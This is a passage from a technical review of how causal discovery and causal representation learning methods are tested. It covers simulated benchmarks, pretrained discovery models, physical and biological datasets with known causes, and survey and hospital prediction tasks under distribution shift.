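Standardizing the finished data removes only part of the problem. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus noise with variance 1, the first two variables have a correlation of 0.71, while the tenth and eleventh have a correlation of 0.95. Standardization doesn't change correlations, so an algorithm can still work out the order from how well the other variables explain each one. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) therefore standardize each variable as soon as they generate it, before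 computing its effects. Every neighbouring pair in the chain then has a correlation of 0.71. They prove that, for linear models whose graphs have no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, an algorithm cannot learn more than the equivalence class from data generated this way. It sometimes can from data standardized at the end, if it has some information about the range of the weights.

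Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks should remove both patterns. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) treats the growth in variance as a simulation artifact but argues that how well each variable is explained by the others reflects real causal structure. It also reports that internal standardization leaves a mild pattern in the opposite direction, which is stronger in denser graphs. Removing one artifact may therefore introduce another.

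Still, the criticism has changed how researchers build and run tests. Some now standardize variables during generation, and others include a trivial method as a control. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes standardization among eight stress tests for causal discovery from time series. One method derived from NOTEARS did poorly on the raw data and well after standardization, the reverse of what Reisach and colleagues found for NOTEARS itself. The effect of scale in one type of data may therefore not carry over to another.

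### Pretrained discovery models

A newer approach trains a neural network on a huge number of simulated tables whose graphs are known. Given a new table, the network outputs a graph in one pass, without running a search for that dataset. The simulator matters more than before, because it supplies the training data as well as the test data.

In *DAG-FM*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) use one network to find a variable with no effects and another to find its causes, then remove the variable and repeat. Their simulator mixes several kinds of equation and standardizes each variable during generation. They prove that unlimited data determine the causal graph if the equations belong to four known families and some further conditions hold, including that there are no hidden confounders.

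In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train their model on as wide a range of graphs, equations, noise and sample sizes as they can. The model also accepts data from interventions, with a marker showing which variable each intervention changed.

Both papers report F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The table also includes PC and AVICI, an earlier pretrained model. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares them using AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

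| Method | Measure | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-FM | F1 | 0.67 | 0.42 (protein signalling) |
| TabCausal, observation only | F1 | 0.81 | 0.32 (13 datasets) |
| TabCausal, with interventions | F1 | 0.95 | 0.42 (7 datasets) |
| AVICI | AUROC | 97.8 | 62.3 (protein signalling) |
| PC | AUROC | 61.1 | 67.1 (protein signalling) |

The protein-signalling data are measurements of 11 proteins in cells, and the reference graph is based on biologists' consensus. AVICI scored 97.8 on simulated data of a kind it had trained on, far above PC, but 62.3 on the protein data, slightly below PC's 67.1. The difference between the methods on the protein data means little because it comes from one small graph, but AVICI's drop from 97.8 is hard to dismiss. Errors in the consensus graph may account for some of the drop.

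DAG-FM did best on the protein data among the pretrained models in its comparison, but only 54% of the arrows it predicted were correct, and it found 35% of the true ones. A developer who used its graph to choose the causes of an outcome would probably miss some causes and include variables that are not causes.

TabCausal also had the highest F1 of the methods tested on real data. It scored 0.32 without interventions, but a control method that regresses variables in a random order scored 0.24, above PC (0.18) and LiNGAM (0.13). The control does somewhat better on F1 than on a count of missing, extra and reversed arrows, where it made about twice as many errors as TabCausal. Simulated interventions helped TabCausal greatly. Real ones may have helped too, but the averages with and without them cover different datasets.

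To find out what lowers AVICI's accuracy, Deng and colleagues retrained it on simulated data that differed from the test data in one respect. Accuracy fell when the type of graph, the noise or the equations differed, and it fell most when the equations did. They then trained it on every type of graph, equation and noise that appeared in the test, but never in the same combinations. For example, the training data paired smooth random functions with uniform noise and linear functions with Gaussian noise, while the test data paired smooth random functions with Gaussian noise. Accuracy still fell, which suggests that the network had learned to recognise particular combinations rather than a general way of telling causes from effects. A different network showed the same weakness.

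Their remedy is to build a new training set for each table:

1. They run an ordinary discovery algorithm on the table to get a starting graph.
2. They make 2,000 random changes to it, tending to keep those that fit the data better with few arrows, and save the last 200 graphs.
3. They fit equations to the real data for each graph, simulate a new table from them and train a network on the results.

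This raised the score on the protein data to 78.9 when NOTEARS supplied the starting graph. With a random starting graph, the score was 58.6, lower than PC's, so much of the gain depended on a good starting graph. Deng and colleagues say that a longer search narrows the gap.

### Rendered scenes

Tests of causal representation learning need images whose hidden variables are known. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos made with graphics and physics software. Its 24 scenes include people in rooms, robots, traffic and simple physical processes, and each scene has between 3 and about 100 hidden variables.

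Four methods that learn without access to the hidden variables were tested on three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. A supervised model that saw the true variables in training served as an upper limit. Performance was measured by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². MCC is the average absolute correlation between true and learned variables, after each true variable is paired with a different learned one to make that average as high as possible. R² is the share of the variance in the true variables explained by a regression on all the learned ones.

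| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change: uses differences between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning: learns which images belong together | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview: matches several views of a scene | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity: assumes few arrows between variables | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised result shows that the images contain nearly all the information about the hidden variables. Three of the other methods kept most of this information but did not separate the variables. In the earlier ball example, a method might learn A and B, which each mix size and brightness equally. A regression can recover size and brightness exactly from them, so R² is 1. But each learned variable has a correlation of only 0.71 with each true one, so the MCC is 0.71. With four variables mixed in the same way, the MCC is 0.5 and R² is still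 1.

A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a representation will help prediction under shift. It shows that the representation has kept the causes of the outcome, but the representation may also have kept the background, and a predictor trained on it can then still rely on the background. Raw pixels would also get a high R² if the regression were flexible enough.

MCC can also understate how well a method recovers the variables. A method that returned the cube of every variable would satisfy the identifiability theorems, but its MCC would be only 0.77 if the variables were Gaussian. This might explain part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.99.

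The scenes did not meet the methods' assumptions. The sufficient-change method needs more than twice as many environments as there are hidden variables that change between them, and the dataset had only four views. The multiview and contrastive methods are designed to recover only groups of variables, so a low MCC is expected for them. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the sufficient-change method's MCC rose clearly, as the theory predicts.

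In another test, on images of people in rooms, this method received wrong labels for the environments. Its R² fell to −6.8, meaning its estimates were far worse than guessing the average every time. Hospital codes are usually correct, but a developer who creates environments by splitting a dataset could face a similar problem. On videos, none of five methods designed for time sequences had an MCC above about 0.25.

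### What a simulation can establish

A single simulated failure can refute a general claim. For example, the two-feature example proves that IRMv1 does not always find the stable predictor. A simulated success is harder to interpret because it may depend on the graph, the equations, the noise or the units. In a simulation, researchers can change these one at a time, which is rarely possible with hospital records.

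Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should improve its synthetic experiments rather than run fewer of them. Real datasets with known causal answers are scarce, and none exist for questions about what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Poinsot and colleagues object that researchers who test their own method often choose the simulated data too, usually with simple equations and with every assumption of the method satisfied.

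Fitting a simulator to real data doesn't necessarily solve this. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, a popular tool that learns from a real or partly simulated dataset and generates new data for testing estimates of treatment effects. In one published example, the true average effect was 4.02, and the average effect in the generated data was off by only 0.17. When they repeated the process with 20 random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. Across 100 versions of the original dataset, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The ranking of the tested methods also changed, so a researcher who used a single seed could easily have picked the wrong method as the best.

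More rigorous tests would vary the simulated system widely and break the assumptions on purpose. Yi and colleagues do this for time series, testing 11 algorithms in more than 110,000 runs on data with problems such as hidden confounders, measurement error and missing values. No algorithm was best in every scenario, though neural networks did best in most. But they report each algorithm's results at the settings that scored best against the true graph. In practice the true graph is unknown, so these results are probably optimistic.

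Even a thorough simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of. In the earlier sepsis example, simulated hospital records would reveal the mismatch between monitors only if the designers had included the monitors in the simulation.

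## Experiments on physical and biological systems with known causes

Real measurements contain problems that nobody designed, but researchers can score a causal method on them only if they know the causes from another source. In a laboratory, they may have set the causes themselves, or altered them and recorded what changed. In nature, the causes are occasionally obvious, as in a river, where water that passes an upstream gauge later reaches the gauges downstream.

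Such tests are fairly common but narrow. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 62% used some real data and 20% used only synthetic data. But about 80% of the real datasets had 20 or fewer variables, and 35% of the papers that used real data used only the protein-signalling measurements, whose reference graph differs from study to study. In 89% of cases where a real dataset included interventions, researchers did not check whether a method could predict the effect of an intervention it had not seen.

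### The light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues tested CRL on the light tunnel, whose hidden variables they controlled. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs at one end shines through two rotatable polarizing filters to a camera. The five hidden variables are the brightness of each colour and the angles of the two filters. Other sensors measure the light at three positions, the current that the lamp draws and, with some noise, the two angles. A CRL method has to recover the hidden variables from the images or sensor readings.

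This should be an easy case. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the lamp's brightness until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light by a simple law that depends on the angle between them. Reflections off the frames show where each filter is, so different inputs produce different images. In the supervised check described earlier, a small network trained on 5,000 labelled images reached an R² of 0.976. Gamella and colleagues also drew the inputs from causal models that satisfied each method's assumptions. Only the step from inputs to measurements could violate those assumptions, so the test can't show whether the causal models are realistic.

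One method from each of three families was run on both real and simulated measurements. The simulated images came from a small network that imitates the camera without its noise. The table gives the results for two of the three methods.

| Method and score | Perfect score | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: mean correlation with the true inputs | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL: errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
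| CITRIS: average R² between each input and the learned variables assigned to it | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² between an input and learned variables assigned to another | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Contrastive CRL compares environments that differ by an intervention on one hidden variable. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 from the unaltered system and 10,000 for an intervention on each of the five inputs. It recovered the inputs fairly well from simulated images but failed on real ones, where five runs with different random starting points produced very different graphs. The graph scores count a reversed arrow as two errors. Gamella and colleagues kept as many arrows as the true graph contains, which improved the scores but relied on information a developer wouldn't have.

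They attribute the failure to noise. The lamp dims its LEDs by switching them on and off 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in a complicated way, and the sensors add more noise. The filter angles change the strength of both effects, so the noise isn't just a random amount added to each pixel. The version of contrastive CRL that they tested assumes no noise, so the noise may prevent it from detecting the interventions. This explanation is plausible, but the simulated images also lack any other detail that the imitating network failed to learn, so adding realistic noise to them would be a more direct test.

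CITRIS learns from sequences, so Gamella and colleagues gave it a series of 100,000 measurements, 80,000 of them for training, with labels showing which input they had intervened on at each step. It failed about as badly on the simulated images as on the real ones, so noise can't be the main reason. Its theory also allows for noisy observations.

The multiview method recovered the three colours from the images and the light sensors, even though different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates one of its assumptions. It failed on a task that looks easier, recovering a filter's angle from the images and a sensor that measures that angle almost perfectly. The part of the model that handled the angle sensor worked, but the part that handled the images missed the angle. When trained with labels, the same image network found both angles with an R² of 0.993, so it could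 extract the information from the images but did not learn to do so without labels. Results on simulated data were similar.

The failures on simulated data are in some ways more worrying than the failure caused by noise, because even where an identifiability theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right solution. Gamella and colleagues searched over many settings, ran preliminary tests on the kind of synthetic data used in the original papers, and got help from the inventors of two of the methods. They still found that small choices in preparing the data or designing the network could drastically change the results. Contrastive CRL, for example, failed when the noise in the hidden variables didn't have a mean of zero. Methods often lacked public, well-documented code, which limited which ones they could test.

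A method that can't recover five settings of a lamp and two filters will probably do poorly on a hospital scan too, but success on such a simple system doesn't show that a method will work on the scan. The failures also don't show that other CRL methods would fail, or that the same methods would fail with different networks.

The tunnel seems easier to work with when the variables are already measured. *CDFM* (2026) describes a causal discovery model, pretrained entirely on synthetic data, that recovered the graph among the tunnel's measured variables well. Finding the variables in the pixels may therefore be the harder part, although the two experiments differed in their methods and research questions.

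### A river network

Rivers offer a known graph at a much larger scale, and nobody controls the inputs. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh et al., 2025) contains river flow measurements taken every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023 at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. In its graph, an arrow runs from each station to the next one downstream. The researchers derived the arrows from official records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, and checked each one by hand.

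The graph is simple, but several features of the data make it harder to recover. Rain falls on several rivers at once and acts as a hidden confounder. Water travels faster when the river is high, so the delay between cause and effect varies, but many discovery methods assume it is fixed. Dams, canals and tides also distort the flow.

Stein and colleagues could not feasibly run the methods on the whole network, so they drew thousands of small groups of stations from it. The table shows AUROC for groups of five stations in eastern Germany. In the chains, each station has at most one station directly upstream. For the last column, the researchers removed a station where a river splits, which left the branches with a hidden common cause.

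| Method | Random groups | Chains | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger average flow is downstream | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Each station flows into the next larger one | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Linear Granger method | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| VarLiNGAM (LiNGAM for time series) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| PCMCI (related to PC) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DYNOTEARS (related to NOTEARS) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
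| Pretrained network | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Same network after further training on Bavarian rivers | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The first two methods only compare average flows, yet they match or beat several established algorithms. They rely on the fact that rivers gain water as they flow downstream, which the general algorithms aren't given. Among the established methods, linear Granger was the most reliable and one of the simplest, since it only tests whether the past of one series helps to predict another. As in the time-series tests of Yi and colleagues, the scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from each method's best settings.

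The network was pretrained on synthetic time series, and its score on random groups rose from 0.65 to 0.86 after further training on Bavarian rivers with known causal graphs. So a discovery method can learn what causal relations look like in a particular field, but it needs a closely related system whose graph is already known, which a hospital would rarely have. Even this network did much worse when the common cause was hidden.

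The scores also depended on the period the data covered. On data from 42 stations around the Elbe, DYNOTEARS scored 0.79 with all five years, 0.60 with a nearly rainless month and 0.80 with a month of flooding. PCMCI did best in the dry month, so a large disturbance can help one algorithm and not another.

### Gene deletions in yeast

In biology the causal graph is usually unknown, but researchers can switch off a gene and see which others respond. Peters and colleagues used such data to test invariant causal prediction, which looks for features whose relation to an outcome is the same in every environment. The data covered the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in two environments, one made up of 160 samples of ordinary yeast and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene.

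Peters and colleagues used the strain without gene A to check predictions about whether A influences gene B, so the method couldn't train on that strain. They split the strains into three groups and trained only on the two that didn't contain it. They also left out any strain without B, because deleting B intervenes on the outcome. For each B, an ordinary regression method shortlisted ten possible causes, and invariant causal prediction tested sets of up to three of them. If no set fitted the data reasonably well, the method made no prediction.

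A prediction counted as correct if, in the strain without A, the activity of B fell within the highest or lowest 1% of its values in ordinary yeast. By this criterion, 9.2% of random guesses would be correct. The method made eight predictions that could be checked with the available strains, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four of eight right less than 0.1% of the time. The comparison with several other methods used the eight strongest predictions of each. GIES, a version of GES that uses interventions, got two right, as did a method based on PC. Ranking pairs by correlation got one or two right, depending on the data.

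This is good evidence that invariance can identify real causes in messy data, especially since the other methods did no better than chance. The result depends somewhat on the settings, though. When Peters and colleagues accepted models that fitted less well, only 9 of the method's 21 predictions were correct, which is still far above chance.

However, the method finds very few effects. At a rate of 9.2%, roughly 800,000 of the nine million or so pairs would count as effects. Some of those are flukes, because a gene that doesn't respond will still land in the extreme 2% about one time in fifty, but even without those, eight predictions are a tiny fraction of the total. The criterion also counts indirect causes, and Peters and colleagues kept only the cases where the method identified a single cause. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find all the parents of an outcome,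 which a predictor based on the parents needs.

### Gene suppression in human cells

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a larger test based on experiments on two human cell lines, K562 and RPE1, with about 163,000 cells of each. In most cells, a gene-editing tool had suppressed a single gene, chosen from 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. More than 10,000 cells of each line had no gene suppressed.

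They scored the predicted graphs in two main ways, using cells held out from training:

- For each predicted arrow A → B, they measured how much the distribution of B's activity changes when A is suppressed. A larger average change is better.
- For pairs with no predicted path from A to B, they counted how often suppressing A changes B anyway. This share is the false omission rate, and lower is better.

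Chevalley and colleagues found that methods given interventional data did no better than methods given only data from unaltered cells, although in theory they should. GIES, for example, did no better than its observational counterpart, GES. The top-ranked method on K562 was GRNBoost, which measures how well one gene's activity predicts another's and does not use causal theory. The top-ranked method on RPE1 was the trivial one that sorts variables by variance, which had also exposed the flaw in simulated benchmarks.

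Computational limits explain part of this. Most of the causal methods couldn't handle hundreds of genes at once, so the researchers ran them on smaller groups and merged the results. Every gene outside a group then became a possible hidden confounder for the genes inside it.

Newer methods do gain from interventions. *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning method in a 2023 contest based on these data. The method labels correlated pairs of genes as probable links, trains a classifier on the genes' average activity before and after suppression, and then uses the classifier to correct the labels. Suppressing the first gene significantly changed the second in 70% of the 1,000 pairs in K562 that the method ranked most likely without any interventional data. The figure was 99.5% when the method used all the interventional data.

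That figure is weaker evidence of causal discovery than it seems, because the held-out cells come from the same suppressions as the training cells. A method can therefore observe directly in the training data that gene B responds to gene A. MeanDifference does this by ranking pairs by how much B's average activity changes when A is suppressed, and it scored slightly higher than PSGRN on K562. It did worse than PSGRN on RPE1 and in Song and colleagues' comparison of the predictions with databases of known gene interactions. A harder test holds out every cell in which a given gene was suppressed. MeanDifference can't be used in that test, but PSGRN still found pairs whose average effect was more than twice as large as that of GRNBoost's pairs.

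PSGRN's graph also missed most of the effects. Even with all the data, 82% of the K562 pairs it treated as unconnected did respond to suppression, the lowest rate of any method in the comparison. A list of 1,000 pairs out of some 386,000 can be almost perfectly accurate and still leave out most of an outcome's causes. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* partly remedies this by predicting the results of suppressions that nobody has carried out and adding them to the data, which significantly lowered the false omission rate of leading methods from the contest.

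The most recent comparison, Sprengel and Velten's (2026) *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tests the same question on both simulated and real cells. On simulated networks of ten genes, it scored methods with a variant of F1 that puts more weight on avoiding false arrows. AVICI scored 0.92, DCDI (a neural method that uses interventions) 0.90, MeanDifference 0.80 and GIES 0.76. GRNBoost2, which ignores which gene was suppressed, scored 0.53. Interventions clearly helped, as the theory predicts. But GIES fell to 0.30 on networks of 40 genes, and DCDI couldn't finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50.

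The algorithms performed unreliably on real melanoma cells. Sprengel and Velten attribute this to noise in the cells and the measurements, and to the difficulty of running the algorithms on many genes. They had no true graph for these cells, so the real and simulated scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, four years after CausalBench, the advantage of interventional data is much easier to demonstrate in simulations than in real cells.

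### Assumptions that the data violate

Hidden confounders are probably the most serious problem. Brouillard and colleagues note that gene datasets usually record one type of molecule, while the network also involves proteins, enzymes and other molecules. Brain recordings are even less complete, covering thousands of neurons out of billions. Both systems contain many feedback loops, which most discovery methods assume are absent.

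Interventions also don't always match their labels. A tool aimed at one gene may alter others, and the product of a deleted gene can persist in the cell. Either problem can mislead a method that relies on knowing the target. Invariant causal prediction doesn't need to know the target, but it can still reject the true parents if an intervention has an unnoticed effect on the outcome's own mechanism. Single-cell sequencing adds measurement error because it often misses genes with low activity and records their activity as zero.

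In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems when they tried to use RPE1 data for prediction under shift. They took ten highly active genes, chose one at random as the outcome, and trained on data from unaltered cells and three kinds of intervention. Invariant causal prediction rejected all 512 possible sets of features, leaving none to use for prediction. They attributed this result to the many unrecorded variables.

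## Tests on survey and hospital records

Like the gene data, surveys and hospital records leave out many causes. Researchers also can't check a causal graph by experiment, because they can't assign people an education or a disease. But they can test directly whether a predictor built on causes keeps its accuracy in a new state, school or group of patients, which is what a developer wants to know.

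Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran this test on 16 tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of them come from TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues for distribution shift in tabular data. In each task, a model trains on one group of people and makes predictions for another. The last column below gives the number of features in each of the three main sets that Nastl and Hardt compared.

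| Outcome | Training domain | New domain | Causal / arguably causal / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 4 / 17 / 25 |
| Income above $56,000 | Other US regions | New England | 4 / 15 / 23 |
| Voted for president | Other US regions | The South | 8 / 36 / 54 |
| High blood pressure | Normal weight or underweight | Overweight or obese | 5 / 14 / 18 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 5 / 39 / 40 |
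| Death in hospital | Other or no insurance | Medicare | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 |

### Sorting the features

Nobody knows the true causal parents of these outcomes, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a doctor. The diabetes task shows how they did it:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences them. For diabetes these are education, sex, marital status and having ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes.
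- Arguably causal features include those four and 13 others that plausibly influence diabetes, even if diabetes may also influence them. Examples are weight, diet, exercise, income and current smoking. A diagnosis may make someone give up smoking, but it can't change whether they ever smoked.
- Six features are probably anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke.
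- The other two features, state and survey year, have no clear causal role.

The narrow set probably leaves out some true causes, and the broad one probably includes some effects, so neither is the complete set of parents that the worst-case guarantee requires.

For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had several usable training domains, and tried 50 settings of each, for a total of 42,000 models. Within each kind, they kept the settings with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains, so the new domain did not influence this choice. They then compared the feature sets by their best combinations of training-domain and new-domain accuracy. To this comparison they added the best results Gardner and colleagues had reported, which probably gave the full feature set a few extra chances to do well.

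### Accuracy and shift gaps

Allowing for sampling error, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, in both the training domains and the new domain. Models that used the arguably causal features also beat those that used the causal features in all 16. In the new domain, accuracy differed between feature sets by only about one percentage point for diabetes, but by many times more for income.

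The causal features did no better on the shift gap. Models using them lost significantly more accuracy than models using all the features in seven tasks. They lost less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and only because the causal model predicted survival for nearly everyone. In seven tasks the causal features were so weak that the models mostly predicted the more common outcome. The arguably causal features and all the features had indistinguishable shift gaps in 15 tasks.

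The shift gap is a crude measure of stability, though. A rule that predicts nobody has diabetes uses no features, so it can't rely on an unstable one, but it still loses 4.7 points in the new domain because diabetes is more common there. In the poverty task, always guessing the more common outcome loses 21.6 points. A predictor based on the true causes could lose accuracy in the same way.

Reddy and colleagues compared the same feature sets on several TableShift tasks and averaged the results over five random settings of each method. The table gives average accuracy in the training domains, followed by accuracy in the new domain. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training group.

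| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 81.2% → 69.9% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 85.2% → 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 80.5% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% | 83.6% → 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% → 69.6% | 83.8% → 73.5% | 78.4% → 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% → 61.2% | 68.2% → 63.0% | 71.2% → 64.9% |
| V-REx | 54.4% → 56.6% | 62.3% → 63.5% | 59.7% → 63.1% |

The causal features did worst in the new domain with every method, but the arguably causal features did slightly better there than the full set with three of the five methods. With XGBoost, the most accurate method, adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones improved performance in the new domain by 6.8 points, and adding all the remaining features improved it by only 0.3. Most of the loss therefore came from leaving out plausible causes, and the evidence against selecting causal features broadly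 is much weaker than the evidence against selecting them narrowly.

### Effects of the outcome, and possible sorting errors

Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But in all five tasks, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

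A model's yes-or-no prediction changes only when a probability crosses 50%. Suppose that 10% of people have diabetes and that high blood pressure triples the odds. High blood pressure alone raises the risk to 25%, so the best prediction is still "no diabetes". For someone whose weight and habits already imply a 35% risk, high blood pressure raises it to 62%, and the best prediction becomes "diabetes".

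To test whether misclassifying features as causal or non-causal could explain their results, Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time, and separately added single features to the arguably causal set. In 14 tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of the features. Using all the features remained the best choice except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will solve an online problem at the first attempt. There, models did better in new schools without one feature, the skill that the problem tested, such as rounding. This feature is a cause, since the skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools.

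The random subsets are a fairly weak check, because the income task has about 8 million possible subsets and a random one will usually omit useful features along with any unstable ones. Nastl and Hardt therefore also removed the non-causal features one at a time. Accuracy in the new domain fell significantly without some of them, such as marital status in the income task and the hospital's identity in the sepsis task.

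### Invariance methods and causal discovery

Eight tasks had enough data from at least two training domains to run IRM, REx and three related methods. None of the five beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any task. In several tasks, their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of ordinary models trained on one of the causal sets (three for IRM and four for REx). Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found something like the causal features or may simply have predicted poorly, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

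The way the settings were chosen may have put IRM at a disadvantage. A heavy invariance penalty usually lowers accuracy in the training domains, so tuning on validation data from those domains tends to select a light penalty, which makes IRM behave much like ERM. But a developer without labelled data from the new domain has the same problem.

Causal discovery algorithms rarely found any parents of the outcome. Invariant causal prediction returned some in one of six tasks, PC in four of 14 and FCI in one of 14. For diabetes, both PC and FCI returned only high blood pressure, which is more likely an effect. For unemployment, PC returned occupation and whether the person had worked recently, but not having worked recently is a result of being unemployed. In a preliminary test on 1,000 people, a newer algorithm called DAS identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.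 The features that PC, FCI and invariant causal prediction selected never predicted better than the arguably causal features.

Empty results are unsurprising because PC often leaves edges undirected and invariant causal prediction can easily select no features. With large samples, the test used in invariant causal prediction may reject every set of features. Nastl and Hardt ran the algorithms on validation data, which for income covered 121,154 people. If these people were split equally between two environments, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average residuals of 1.6% of a standard deviation. It could therefore reject a set of features that is stable enough in practice.

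*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids testing every set of features by building a rule of the form "A and B and C" one condition at a time. It rejects a condition if, among the people whom that condition rules out, the outcome's frequency differs between environments. The method was tested on six of the same datasets. In four, it used more of the features that Nastl and Hardt call causal than the ordinary version did. Its error was the same as the ordinary version's in one dataset and higher in the other five, including 32% instead of 27% for income and 46% instead of 38% for hospital readmission. The test data were a random half of each dataset, so these results show how the restriction affects error under familiar conditions, not in a new domain.

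### Weak predictors and mild shifts

Kostin and colleagues give two general reasons why ordinary training often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict the outcome poorly in the place where someone wants to use the model. The second reason fits the many tasks in which the causal model gave almost everybody the same prediction. In the intensive-care tasks, for example, the causal model used only five facts about each patient, while the full model used thousands of measurements.

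A weak but stable predictor can still outperform a stronger, less stable one if the shift is large enough. Nastl and Hardt simulated data with known causes, effects and confounders, and shifted different variables by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Models using all the features predicted best in almost every case. Models using only causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the outcome. The real tasks may contain few shifts of that kind.

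Nastl and Hardt suggest another simple explanation. If the domains are "positive reweightings of one another", meaning that they contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain also has the lowest error in the others. This requires the weights to depend only on the features, which makes the shift a covariate shift. If the weights depend on the outcome, the best classifier can change. In the earlier symptom example, the lower prevalence at the second hospital changed the best guess for a patient with the symptom from ill to healthy.

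Even if P(Y | X) changes, the best guess of Y often stays the same, as when a risk falls from 90% to 70%. The full set of features may therefore keep its advantage in accuracy while its risk estimates become seriously wrong, which would matter to a doctor deciding how urgently to treat someone. Nastl and Hardt got similar results with balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, but that measure also depends only on the guesses.

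Their measurements of concept shift don't clearly support or refute this explanation. The values range from 0.01 for childhood lead exposure to about 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care. Covariate shift plausibly describes the first task but not the second, and models that used all the features performed better in both. The wide range also suggests that the measure isn't comparable between tasks.

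### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the experiment didn't meet the conditions under which causal features should help. They examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift for individual features in three tasks where the causal features did especially badly: income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features with the largest shifts were ones Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulty seeing for health coverage. Many non-causal features barely shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on important confounders.

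Either is possible, but plots of individual features can't establish which. In the earlier lung cancer example, a plot for smoking alone would show concept shift between regions with many hazardous jobs and regions with few, even though the probability of cancer given both smoking and job type is the same across regions. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure whether P(Y | all the causal features) changes.

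Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation, in which

Y := aX + s·(b·R) + noise.

X is the causal feature, R is a group of features labeled non-causal, and b contains the weights on R. In training, s is 1. The model with all the features did better than the model with X alone when s was also 1 in the test data, but worse when s was −1.

However, R appears in the equation for Y, so by the usual definition R is also a cause of Y. Changing s alters the outcome's own mechanism, which the theorem about causal parents assumes stays fixed. The simulation therefore shows the value of dropping features whose relation to the outcome reverses, whether or not they are causes. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and B is the sum of the squared weights in b. The full model then has an error of 1 + (1 − s)²B, and X alone has an error of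 1 + s²B. Dropping R helps only if s falls below one half, which means the relation has lost more than half its strength.

### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. They illustrate the problem with Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. In their simulation, Y increases with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data wrongly estimates a decreasing relation, as do IRM, V-REx and Group DRO.

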